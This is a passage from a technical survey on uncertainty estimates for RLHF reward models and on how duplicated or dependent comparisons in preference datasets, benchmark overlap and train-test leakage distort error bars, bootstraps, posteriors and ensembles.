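Pan, Yang and colleagues compared ensembles with a wider range of methods in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (June 2026). Their reward models predict numerical ratings of single responses instead of the winner of a pair. This makes intervals easier to check because the data include the actual ratings, whereas preference comparisons only record which response won.

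Their own method sets aside 20% of the training data for calibration. The reward model first learns to predict several quantiles of the rating, which divide the range of possible ratings into bands of roughly equal probability. For each held-out response, the method finds the narrowest interval made of one band, then of two neighbouring bands, and so on, and records how many bands it takes to include the actual rating. It then chooses the number of bands that is enough for 90% of the held-out responses, with a small correction. With 1,000 held-out responses, it uses the 901st smallest count. New responses get intervals made of that many bands.

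This procedure is a form of conformal prediction. It guarantees that intervals contain at least 90% of new ratings on average, provided the new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The guarantee no longer holds once reinforcement learning changes the kind of response the language model produces. The intervals cover individual ratings, so they include aleatoric uncertainty and would keep some width even with unlimited data.

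To compare methods, Pan and colleagues kept the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured the prediction error on that half. A reward model without uncertainty estimates got a random half. The mean squared errors were:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
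| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Quantiles with held-out calibration | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

On these three datasets, the ensemble's error was 29%, 68% and 36% lower than the random half's. Some of the improvement may come from averaging several models, which often improves predictions by itself. The rest suggests that disagreement identifies less reliable scores, though the calibrated quantile method did better on every dataset.

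These figures compare how well the methods sort responses but don't measure whether the intervals have the right coverage. Each method also selects its own half of the test set, which affects some measures. On PKU-SafeRLHF, dropout has a lower squared error than the ensemble but explains less of the variance in ratings (86.3% against 88.1%), because the two methods keep different responses. Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that their method reduces over-optimisation, but all their reported experiments are offline, and they leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

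### When the spread is an error bar

Sorting responses by uncertainty only requires the disagreement to be larger where errors are larger. An error bar also has to have the right size, and this depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. Suppose each member's error has variance $s^2$ and the correlation between any two members is $\rho$. In a large ensemble, the standard deviation across members is $s\sqrt{1-\rho}$, while the typical error of their mean is $s\sqrt{\rho}$. The ratio of the two is

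$$\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{error of the mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

When the errors of reward models in a large ensemble have a correlation of 0.5, the spread of the models' scores matches the typical error of their average. At a correlation of 0.9, the spread is only a third of that error, so it understates the uncertainty. Adding more models makes the estimate of the spread more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the error.

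When the bootstrap works as intended, the errors of any two ensemble members have a correlation of 0.5, because all members share the sampling error of the original dataset and resampling adds an independent error of about the same size to each. Changing the seed, the adapter or the pretraining run doesn't fix the ratio of shared to independent error, so the correlation could be anything. The 0.5 figure also covers only sampling error. A preference for long answers that would appear in every dataset of the same kind raises the correlation without increasing the spread between members.

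To isolate the sampling error, a developer could train two ensembles, one on identical data with different seeds, and one with both different seeds and resampled data. Suppose the standard deviations of one response's lead over another are 0.22 and 0.30, respectively. Subtracting the variances gives 0.090 − 0.048 = 0.042, so the part due to the data has a standard deviation of about 0.20. With five members in each ensemble, this difference would be very noisy for any one response, but averaging over many responses would show whether the data or the seeds contribute more.

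Resampling individual comparisons still treats them as independent. If the dataset contains many copies of one comparison, nearly every ensemble member will train on it, and the members can disagree less about similar responses even though the copies add no information.

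## How duplicated and dependent examples enter feedback datasets

Most of the dependence between examples in preference data comes from ordinary ways of collecting it. A judge may rank many responses to one prompt, or a developer may merge two public datasets that overlap. Either can produce thousands of comparisons that share a prompt, a response or a judge. This overlap, like accidental copying, can leave a dataset with less evidence than its size suggests.

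### Copies, repeated labels and shared sources

Two records can be related in several ways, and the second record is not equally redundant in all of them:

| Relation | Example | What the second record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same prompt, responses and verdict, stored twice | Nothing |
| Near-copy | The same record with a slightly reworded prompt | Very little |
| Repeated label | Another judge compares the same two responses | Evidence about how judges split on this pair |
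| Different pair, shared source | Two other responses to the same prompt, or another verdict from the same judge | Some evidence, but usually less than an unrelated comparison |

Records with matching text can still be independent. If two visitors to Chatbot Arena both ask for a joke about cats, their votes are separate draws from the super-population, and the repetition reflects how common the request is. Repetition can also result solely from a mistake, such as a script loading the same file twice. An analyst usually has to know where the records came from to tell these cases apart.

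Some repetition is deliberate. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an OpenAI paper, describes sharing about 5% of tasks between 10 labellers to check how well they agreed. If an analyst stored every label from 1,000 tasks assigned this way as a separate row, the dataset would have 950 + 500 = 1,450 rows, and the 50 shared tasks would account for more than a third of them. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, usually collected only one label per comparison so that labellers could get through more comparisons. This avoids repeated labels, but the comparisons can still share prompts.

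### Many pairs from one prompt

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons to train its InstructGPT models. Labellers ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt, which was faster than comparing one pair at a time. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The 33,207 training prompts therefore produced between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

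The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses carry much less information than their number suggests. Only differences between scores matter in the Bradley-Terry model, so nine responses have eight independent score differences, and the other 28 follow by addition. Thirty-six independent verdicts could form 2³⁶ patterns, about 69 billion, but nine responses have only 362,880 possible rankings without ties. The eight verdicts between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28.

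Ranking makes the pairwise verdicts correlated even when the judge has no real preference. Suppose a judge puts three equally good responses, A, B and C, in random order. Two of the three orders that put A above B also put A above C, so learning the first verdict raises the chance of the second from 1/2 to 2/3. The correlation between the two verdicts is 1/3. In practice, the verdicts also vary together because a labeller who misreads the prompt may misjudge every response to it.

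Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass through it caused the reward model to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training data at the expense of accuracy on new comparisons. They attributed this to each response appearing in $K-1$ pairs. With nine responses, one pass could update the model eight times on the same text, and they had already found that training for more than one pass caused overfitting.

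Their solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together and average their losses:

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y^{+}) - r_\theta(x, y^{-})\big)$$

where $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs. Each training step used 64 prompts and therefore up to 2,304 pairs. The reward model had to process each response only once, which saved computation, and it no longer overfitted. Its accuracy on validation data improved substantially.

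Averaging also changes how much each prompt counts. As Lambert explains, prompts with more responses would otherwise dominate the loss because they generate more pairs. In a plain sum, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four. The average gives both the same weight, although the longer ranking contains more information. This is sensible for training, but neither weighting measures how much independent evidence a ranking provides. Grouping the pairs in training also does not correct an error bar, since a bootstrap that resamples single pairs would still count one ranking of nine responses as 36 examples.

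Prompts can also share a source. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another prompt, allowed at most 200 prompts per user, and kept each user's prompts within a single data split. Even so, customers contributed an average of 5.35 prompts each to the reward model's training data and 27.96 each to its validation data. Calculating an error bar as if the 17,887 validation prompts were unrelated would ignore the fact that many came from the same customer.

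Comparisons can also be grouped by conversation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models and, at each turn, choose which of two responses to continue with. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so the 86,000 comparisons in the core dataset came from roughly 21,500 conversations. Comparisons within a conversation share a judge. They also share much of their text, because each prompt contains the messages from earlier turns, including the responses the worker chose. Each choice therefore partly determines what the worker judges next.

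### The same source in two collections

Developers often merge public datasets, some of which have a common origin. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, pooled several collections to study how reward models respond to different training targets. Two of these were UltraFeedback and a binarised version of it, in which each record has one chosen and one rejected response. Before any removals, their main evaluation set had 24,806 pairs, with 11,300 from UltraFeedback and 10,842 from the binarised version, together 89% of the set.

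To find repeated prompts, Lin and colleagues standardised the character encoding, converted the text to lower case and removed surplus spaces. The 24,806 pairs turned out to contain 14,662 distinct prompts. Lin and colleagues then excluded every pair whose prompt also occurred in another part of the data:

| Where the prompt also occurred | Pairs | Distinct prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training split | 121 | 82 |
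| Validation split | 904 | 861 |
| Test split | 1,252 | 1,193 |
| At least one of the three | 2,245 | 2,108 |

The last row is smaller than the sum of the others because some prompts occurred in more than one split. The exclusions left 22,561 pairs on 12,554 prompts, or about 1.8 pairs per prompt. Removing overlap between splits did not remove repetition within the evaluation set, so Lin and colleagues grouped the pairs by prompt in their main analyses. In some checks, they also treated the two versions of UltraFeedback as one family.

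Even 12,554 may overstate the number of unrelated prompts. The matching procedure finds copies that differ in capital letters or spacing, but it would count "Explain photosynthesis" and "Explain photosynthesis briefly" as two different prompts.

Counting prompts also does not show how the pairs under a single prompt are related. Two pairs may compare four different responses, share one response, or be exact copies. When a dataset is merged with its binarised version, the same two responses can enter once from each. Finding out how often this happens requires comparing the responses as well as the prompts.

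### Prompts shared with a benchmark

Overlap between training data and a benchmark makes the benchmark a less independent test. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled 81,973 preference pairs and trained reward models on them. One of these models reached the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. The RewardBench maintainers then told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

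The suspect prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset written entirely by a language model. In the Magpie method, the model receives only the text that precedes the user's question in a chat, then generates both the question and the answers. The cause of the overlap remains unclear, but the maintainers suspected that the model, Llama 3.1 405B, had been trained on the benchmark's prompts. If so, a generated dataset can contain copies of benchmark prompts even when nobody has copied them from the benchmark.

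Liu and colleagues checked their data and two other public collections with a script from the maintainers, which looks for matching runs of 7 to 13 words:

| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, second version | 460 | 445 |

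The first column of numbers counts affected benchmark prompts, and the second counts matching training prompts. For the second version, Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra. This cut the number of matching training prompts by 92% but the number of affected benchmark prompts by only 32%. Counting only the training prompts would make the overlap seem almost gone.

Comparing the two columns also shows repetition within the training data. In the first Skywork version, 5,402 training prompts matched 673 benchmark prompts, so each matched benchmark prompt had at least eight matches on average. In Preference 700K, the average was at least 19. Many of these training prompts must therefore share wording. But they aren't necessarily copies, because a run of seven words can be a stock phrase such as "write a Python function that takes a".

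When Liu and colleagues retrained on the second version, which removed the overlap, the smaller model's average benchmark score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger model's from 93.8 to 94.3. However, the smaller model lost 1.1 points on ordinary chat, and the larger one lost 1.5 on difficult chat. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences different from those scored as correct on RewardBench. This is plausible, because examples with the same prompt can have different responses or verdicts. If the overlap had inflated the overall score, removing it should have lowered that score, so the retraining suggests that this particular overlap did not. It doesn't show whether overlap inflates scores for Preference 700K or Nectar, where the shared prompts may come with different verdicts.

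### Judges who supply many labels

A few people can supply most of a large dataset. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their crowdworkers, roughly 20 of them accounted for about 80% of the data. If the same share applied to the 86,000 comparisons in the core dataset, these workers would have supplied an average of about 3,400 each.

Labellers have consistent habits, and reward models can learn them. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The models predicted the preferences of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the unfamiliar group with 69.6%. The small gap is reassuring for InstructGPT, but it suggests that judgements from the same people share something beyond the quality of the responses. With 20 labellers instead of 40,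 each person's habits would influence the result more.

Adding judges helps less if they share a habit. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to check facts carefully, and found that the workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A second group of crowdworkers, recruited and instructed in the same way, would probably make the same mistake. The two groups would then agree, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that the responses with broken links were better.

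### One AI judge for most of a dataset

With AI judges, a single source can dominate even more. The Skywork dataset combines labels from people, from GPT-4 and from ArmoRM, an existing reward model:

| Judge | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 59,539 | 73% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |

ArmoRM thus produces nearly three quarters of the verdicts. It applies the same learned function to every response, so a mistaken preference for some feature will recur wherever that feature appears, and asking it to label the same pair again would add no information. A person who judges thousands of pairs, by contrast, gets tired or changes their mind, and some of the resulting errors cancel out.

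Liu and colleagues found signs of such an error in ArmoRM's scores. It often scored responses from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters higher than those from models with 70 billion, although the larger models generally write better responses. They suspected a rating bias and subtracted a constant from the scores of the weaker models' responses before choosing which pairs to keep.

An error of this kind does not necessarily change the verdicts, because both responses in a Magpie pair come from the same model and a fixed bonus for that model raises both scores equally. The bonus does affect which pairs enter the dataset, because Liu and colleagues selected pairs by their average score. A bias towards some style of writing would be more harmful, because two responses from the same model can differ in style, and the bias could reverse verdicts in the same direction throughout the 59,539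 pairs.

Like the Skywork data, Preference 700K relies on AI judges. According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels for its pairs, which number about 700,000 and come from eight sources. If the same few models judged most of these sources, merging them adds less variety than it seems to.

### Selection that favours similar items

Examples can also become dependent after collection, when a developer uses a model to decide which ones to keep. For the safety part of their data, Liu and colleagues kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already classified correctly. They did this because the full set reduced the model's general performance more than it improved safety. But the earlier model had learned from the other datasets, so the 6,709 remaining pairs agree with those datasets partly because the filter removed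 the ones that didn't.

Active learning can also fill a dataset with similar items. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, using the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Gleave and Irving tested ensembles on the same data. The 92,858 training comparisons cover only about 14,000 distinct posts, an average of 6.6 per post.

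A standard selection rule, called BALD, looks for comparisons on which the members of an ensemble disagree. If member $k$ gives the first response a probability $p_k$ of winning, the score is

$$U = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. The score is zero if two members both predict 50%, but 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 if one predicts 10% and the other 90%. BALD therefore targets epistemic rather than aleatoric uncertainty.

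Labelling comparisons in batches can introduce redundancy because BALD scores each comparison separately and picks the highest scores. If the ensemble is uncertain about one pair of summaries of a post, it is likely to be uncertain about other pairs from that post, so several enter the batch together. Labelling one pair would reduce the uncertainty about the rest, but the scores do not change until the batch is complete and the ensemble has been retrained. Melo and colleagues found that only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct, and that some posts appeared more than ten times in the first batch.

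Their alternative, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the score. This term is larger for prompts in sparsely populated regions of the embedding space. BAL-PM updates it after every choice, so it shrinks as the batch gains similar prompts. For almost all of training, no batch contained the same prompt twice. BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer comparisons than random selection to predict new verdicts on Reddit summaries equally well, and 68% fewer on news summaries, which were not in the training data. BALD did no better than random selection on the Reddit data.

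Gleave and Irving had also found no gain from choosing comparisons by disagreement, and Melo and colleagues suggest that redundancy is part of the reason. Redundancy clearly affected the BALD batches of Melo and colleagues, but it explains the earlier result less well. Gleave and Irving picked each comparison from 16 random candidates, which would rarely include several summaries of the same post. Poor uncertainty estimates, which Melo and colleagues also mention, may have mattered more in that experiment.

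Choosing distinct prompts reduces redundancy but does not make the examples independent draws from the super-population. BALD and BAL-PM both choose comparisons using an ensemble trained on earlier verdicts, so a different verdict in the first batch could change which comparisons enter the second. BAL-PM also favours unusual prompts. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that it may select nonsensical prompts as if they were informative when those prompts are scattered across the embedding space.

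## What duplicates and dependence do to each method

When comparisons share prompts or judges, or are accidental copies, a dataset has fewer independent comparisons than rows. The ordinary versions of standard-error formulas, bootstraps, posteriors and bootstrapped ensembles treat every row as independent, so their error bars are too narrow.

### The design effect

Suppose judges compare systems A and B on $k$ prompts, with $m$ comparisons for each prompt. Every score has variance $s^2$. Two scores from the same prompt have correlation $\rho$, called the intra-cluster correlation, and scores from different prompts are independent. The variance of the average of all $n = km$ scores contains $n$ variances. It also contains $n(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho s^2$, because each score shares its prompt with $m-1$ others:

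$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\big[n s^2 + n(m-1)\rho s^2\big] = \frac{s^2}{n}\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

The factor in the last brackets is the design effect. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people within neighbourhoods. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent comparisons that would give an equally precise estimate.

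If A's 600 wins in 1,000 comparisons came from 200 prompts with five comparisons each, the interval would depend on $\rho$ as follows:

| $\rho$ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 57.0% to 63.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 714 | 56.4% to 63.6% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 333 | 54.7% to 65.3% |
| 1 | 5 | 200 | 53.2% to 66.8% |

At $\rho = 1$, all five verdicts on a prompt agree, so four are redundant. At $\rho = 0.5$, half of the variance in the verdicts comes from differences between prompts. A's win rate would vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points around the average of 60%.

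Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of test prompts written from shared templates. With a correlation of 0.1, ten prompts per template produce a design effect of 1.9. Twenty-five per template produce a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

Adding comparisons to the same $k$ prompts soon stops helping, because the effective sample size cannot exceed $k/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between comparisons on the same prompt. For 200 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 400. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, is close to its limit. It has about 45 question variants per rule, with a correlation of about 0.9 within each rule. The design effect is therefore about 40, and the benchmark is worth roughly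 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widens the 95% margin on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

Real clusters also vary in size. Anglin, following Kish, substitutes the average cluster size for $m$, which works well when the sizes are similar. Repeating the derivation with $m_c$ comparisons in cluster $c$ replaces $m$ with $\sum_c m_c^2/n$, which gives large clusters more influence. Suppose 500 judges supply one comparison each and ten judges supply 50 each. The average is about 2 comparisons per judge, but $\sum_c m_c^2/n$ is 25.5. If verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 2.2, whereas using the average would give 1.05.

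The design effect also multiplies the number of comparisons an evaluator needs. By the formula in Lee (2026), *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, about $2.63/\delta^2$ independent judgements give a 90% chance of detecting a win rate that differs from 50% by $\delta$. A true win rate of 56% requires 731. With five judgements per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between judgements on the same prompt, the evaluator would need three times as many, or about 2,200 judgements on 440 prompts.

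### Bootstraps on a copied dataset

Exact copies are clusters with a correlation of 1. Suppose A wins 120 of 200 comparisons and a script loads the file five times, so the dataset has 1,000 rows and 600 wins for A. The win rate is still 60%. Its standard error should be 3.46 points, but the usual formula gives 1.55.

Both bootstraps wrongly count copies as independent examples. Copying doesn't change the spread of the scores, $S^2$, but it increases the number $S^2$ is divided by. Efron's variance falls from $S^2/200$ to $S^2/1000$, and the variance from Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap falls from $S^2/201$ to $S^2/1001$. With $m$ copies of every example, both standard errors shrink by a factor of about $\sqrt{m}$.

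This happens because each copy enters a resample separately. When an analyst resamples the original 200 comparisons, each comparison's count has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. In the copied file, the total count for a comparison's five rows has mean 5 and standard deviation $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.2, or only 45% of the mean. Each comparison's share of the resample therefore varies too little. In Rubin's version, adding up five exponential draws for each original comparison gives Dirichlet(5, ..., 5) weights instead of Dirichlet(1, ..., 1). Barrientos and Peña use this effect deliberately when they bootstrap small subsets of a large dataset, but in their case the additional examples really exist.

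The narrow intervals miss the true value far more often than they should. In large samples, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval is:

| Copies of each example | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 46% |

The sandwich formula does not correct for duplicates if the analyst applies it row by row. Copying the rows leaves the average curvature and the variation of the gradients unchanged, but the formula still divides by the number of rows, so copying shrinks the estimated variance.

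Weaker dependence reduces coverage less. Anglin simulated a classifier tested on about three texts per person, with an intra-cluster correlation of about 0.1. Nominal 95% intervals from the ordinary bootstrap contained the true value about 92% of the time, even with an artificial success and failure added to stabilise them. This is close to the 92.6% coverage predicted from the design effect of 1.2. With 30 texts per person and the same correlation, the predicted coverage would be 68%.

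### Posteriors and the curvature matrix

A posterior multiplies the likelihoods of the rows, so including every comparison $m$ times raises the likelihood to the power $m$. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, a uniform prior gives the posterior Beta(61, 41) and a 95% interval from 50.2% to 69.1%. If the dataset contains five copies of each comparison, with no new judgments, the posterior becomes Beta(301, 201) and the interval narrows to 55.6% to 64.2%. The probability that A's true win rate exceeds 50% rises from 97.7% to more than 99.999%.

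Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested a deliberate version of this. They asked seven language models whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer, and used a Bayesian model to estimate the share of correct answers. They also gave the Bayesian model human labels for some of the answers and varied how heavily these labels counted. The average interval width fell from 0.292 at a weight of 1 to 0.190 at a weight of 3, and to 0.170 when the labelled answers were weighted to balance the unlabelled ones, but the average error of the estimates stayed at about 0.02.

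For a linear reward head, $m$ copies of every comparison change the Laplace curvature matrix to

$$H_m = m\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I$$

Copying multiplies the data part by $m$ but not the prior part, $\lambda I$. It therefore also weakens the prior relative to the data, which can change the fitted weights and the probabilities $p_i$.

In the earlier example, the weight for legal accuracy was 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.57, based on ten comparisons. If each of those comparisons appeared five times in the dataset, the weight would rise to 1.24 and its standard deviation would fall to 0.32. For a pair that differs by one point in legal accuracy, the interval for the chance of a win would narrow from 44–88% to 65–87%. With 100 copies of each comparison, the standard deviation would be 0.08, close to the 0.07 for the clarity weight, which was based on 990 separate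 comparisons. A developer who used these figures to decide which labels to buy would wrongly conclude that the dataset covered legal accuracy well.

When clusters are only partly redundant, an analyst can replace the row count in the binomial likelihood with the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls this a first-order heuristic, because the design effect corrects only the variance and the full distribution of the counts may have a different shape.

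### Ensembles that disagree too little

Some of the disagreement in a bootstrapped ensemble comes from members that did not train on a particular comparison. If a dataset has $n$ distinct comparisons with $m$ copies each, a resample consists of $mn$ draws, and all of them miss a given comparison with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{mn} \rightarrow e^{-m}$$

The probability that a bootstrap resample leaves out every copy of an example is 37% if the example appears once in the dataset, 14% if it appears twice and 0.7% if it appears five times. With the random weights of 0 or 2 that Gleave and Irving used, the probability that every copy gets weight 0 falls from 50% for one copy to 3% for five.

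In large samples, the variance due to the data falls by a factor of $m$, while the variance due to random seeds need not change. In the earlier example, the seeds contributed a standard deviation of 0.22 and the data contributed 0.20. Five copies of every item would reduce the data's contribution to 0.09 and the total from 0.30 to 0.24. A developer comparing the two sources would wrongly conclude that the limited dataset hardly mattered. If we leave the seeds aside, the correlation between two ensemble members' sampling errors rises from 0.5 to $m/(m+1)$, or 0.83, and the ensemble's spread is only 45% of the actual error.

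Copies can also affect how well the members learn, even if each trains on the full dataset. One pass through a file with five copies of each comparison amounts to five passes through the original data, which can cause the kind of overfitting that OpenAI saw when it trained on shuffled pairs from ranked responses.

### Uneven copying moves the estimate

If every example is copied the same number of times, the win rate stays correct and only its error bar is wrong. Uneven copying can also change the win rate. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B, but ten of A's 40 losses appear in the dataset ten times each. The dataset then has 130 losses, and A's win rate falls to 31.6%. The naive interval runs from 25.0% to 38.2% and excludes the original 60%. A's Bradley-Terry score relative to B falls from 0.41 to −0.77, so B now ranks above A.

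If example $i$ has score $x_i$ and appears $c_i$ times, the change in the average is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i x_i}{\sum_i c_i} - \bar{x} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c, x)}{\bar{c}}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average number of copies. Here the covariance is −0.54 and $\bar{c}$ is 1.9, which gives a change of −28.4 points. Collecting more data would not remove it if the same process went on copying losses more often than wins.

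If the number of copies has nothing to do with the verdict, the estimate is right on average but less precise. Kish's formula for unequal weights gives the effective sample size as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2} = \frac{190^2}{90 \times 1^2 + 10 \times 10^2} \approx 33$$

An average over the 190 rows is therefore only as precise as an average over 33 independent comparisons. It is less precise than an average over the original 100 comparisons because ten of them now account for more than half of the weight.

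The effective sample size corrects the interval's width but not its centre. With $n_{\text{eff}}$ = 33, the interval around 31.6% runs from 15.7% to 47.4%, which still excludes 60%. The resampling methods, posteriors and ensembles would not reveal the problem, because they all start from the same distorted proportions. A reward model trained on these rows would learn to favour whatever the winning responses in the ten copied comparisons had in common.

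### Leakage into held-out data

Developers often check a reward model on comparisons that they left out of its training. A bootstrap provides such comparisons automatically, because each resample omits about 37% of the rows. But if an omitted row has $m-1$ copies elsewhere in the dataset, at least one of them is in the resample with probability of about $1 - e^{-(m-1)}$. A random split that puts 80% of the rows in the training set has the same problem:

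| Copies of each example | Omitted row has a copy in the resample | Test row has a copy in the 80% training set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 80% |
| 3 | 86% | 96% |
| 5 | 98% | 99.8% |

When test comparisons also appear in the training set, the test partly measures memorization. Suppose a reward model predicts 65% of new verdicts correctly and 99% of verdicts that it saw in training. If 20% of the test comparisons have copies in the training set, the measured accuracy is about 72%. A confidence interval around that figure would describe the sampling error of accuracy on this mix of old and new comparisons, rather than of accuracy on new ones.

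Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, measured this kind of leakage in classifiers for social media posts. They found exact copies in 18 of 20 datasets. In one experiment, they removed training posts that also appeared in the test set and left the test set unchanged. On Twitter 16, a dataset of rumours, the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision with the share of cases it finds, fell from 62.6 to 51.9, and to 43.0 when they removed near-copies as well. In the five misinformation datasets they checked, the classifiers had labelled about 99% of the copied test posts correctly.

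Twitter 16 is an extreme case. It has only 818 posts, and its scores varied by about 4 points between training runs. Removing the posts also left less training data, which may account for some of the drop. Mu and colleagues conclude that copies had inflated the scores in 14 of the 19 datasets they could test, but removing exact copies changed the score by less than two points in 15 of the 19. The experiment shows that leakage can be serious, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is likely to be for reward models.

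Leakage also makes calibration look better than it is. Suppose a reward model gives its preferred response a 90% chance of winning in each of a large group of comparisons, and is correct on 75% of the new ones and 99% of those it has memorised. If half of the test comparisons are copies of training comparisons, the model will be correct 87% of the time, close to the predicted 90%, and a developer may not notice that it is overconfident on new ones.

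Conformal intervals have the same weakness because their width depends on held-out errors. With 1,000 held-out responses, the procedure of Pan and colleagues sets the width to the 901st smallest band count. Suppose 500 of those responses have copies in the training set, and the reward model has memorised them so well that they need the fewest bands. The 901st smallest count overall is then the 401st smallest among the other 500. Intervals of that width contain about 80% of new ratings instead of 90%.

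Copies that all fall within the held-out set do less harm. If the 1,000 responses are 200 distinct ones with five copies each, coverage still averages about 90%, but its standard deviation across held-out sets rises from 0.9 to about 2.1 percentage points.

Leakage can come from different texts by the same person as well as from exact copies. Anglin warns that a classifier can benefit from a person's habits if that person's texts are in both the training and test sets. If developers plan to use the classifier on new people, they should keep all of a person's texts on one side of the split. The same applies to reward models and the judges who label their data, although a developer who cares only about a fixed group of judges may want the model to learn their habits.

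### A win that counts as two matches

Some repetition comes from the scoring rule, not from copied data. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Chatbot Arena enters each tie in the Bradley-Terry loss as one win and one loss, and gives each decisive vote a weight of 2, as if the winner had won two matches.

For 600 wins and 400 losses, doubling every weight leaves A's lead at 0.405 but doubles the total curvature from 240 to 480. The variance, calculated as the inverse of the curvature, therefore halves, and the standard error falls from 0.065 to 0.046. The smaller standard error is wrong because there are still only 1,000 votes.

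A sandwich estimator computed per vote avoids the error. Doubling each vote's loss doubles the average curvature $J$ and quadruples $I$, which is an average of squared gradients. The factors cancel:

$$\frac{1}{n}(2J)^{-1}(4I)(2J)^{-1} = \frac{1}{n}J^{-1} I J^{-1}$$

The standard error stays at 0.065. If the analyst instead wrote each vote as two rows and applied the sandwich formula to all 2,000 rows, the result would again be 0.046. A bootstrap is likewise correct only if it redraws votes rather than the doubled rows.

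In the earlier example with 200 ties, the inverse curvature under Arena's weights also gives 0.046, while the per-vote sandwich still gives the correct 0.057. Weights justify a narrower interval only when they represent the number of independent observations each example stands for, not when they represent how much each example should count in the estimate.

### New labels and new prompts

Five rows for the same pair of responses may also be fresh verdicts from five judges. Unlike copies, these add information, because the judges' random errors partly cancel. With $K$ independent labels on each of $n$ prompts, Miller's formula becomes

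$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}$$

More labels shrink the second term, the noise in single votes, but not the first, which comes from the choice of prompts.

Miller's formula and the design effect describe the same dependence. The correlation between two labels on one prompt is $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ divided by $\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$. In Miller's example, with variances of 1/12 and 1/6, the correlation is 1/3. The standard errors for an average win rate of 50% are then:

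| Data | Rows | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one label each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.58 |
| 200 prompts, five fresh labels each | 1,000 | 429 | 2.42 |
| 200 prompts, one label each, stored five times | 1,000 | 200 | 3.54 |
| 200 prompts, unlimited fresh labels | unlimited | 600 | 2.04 |

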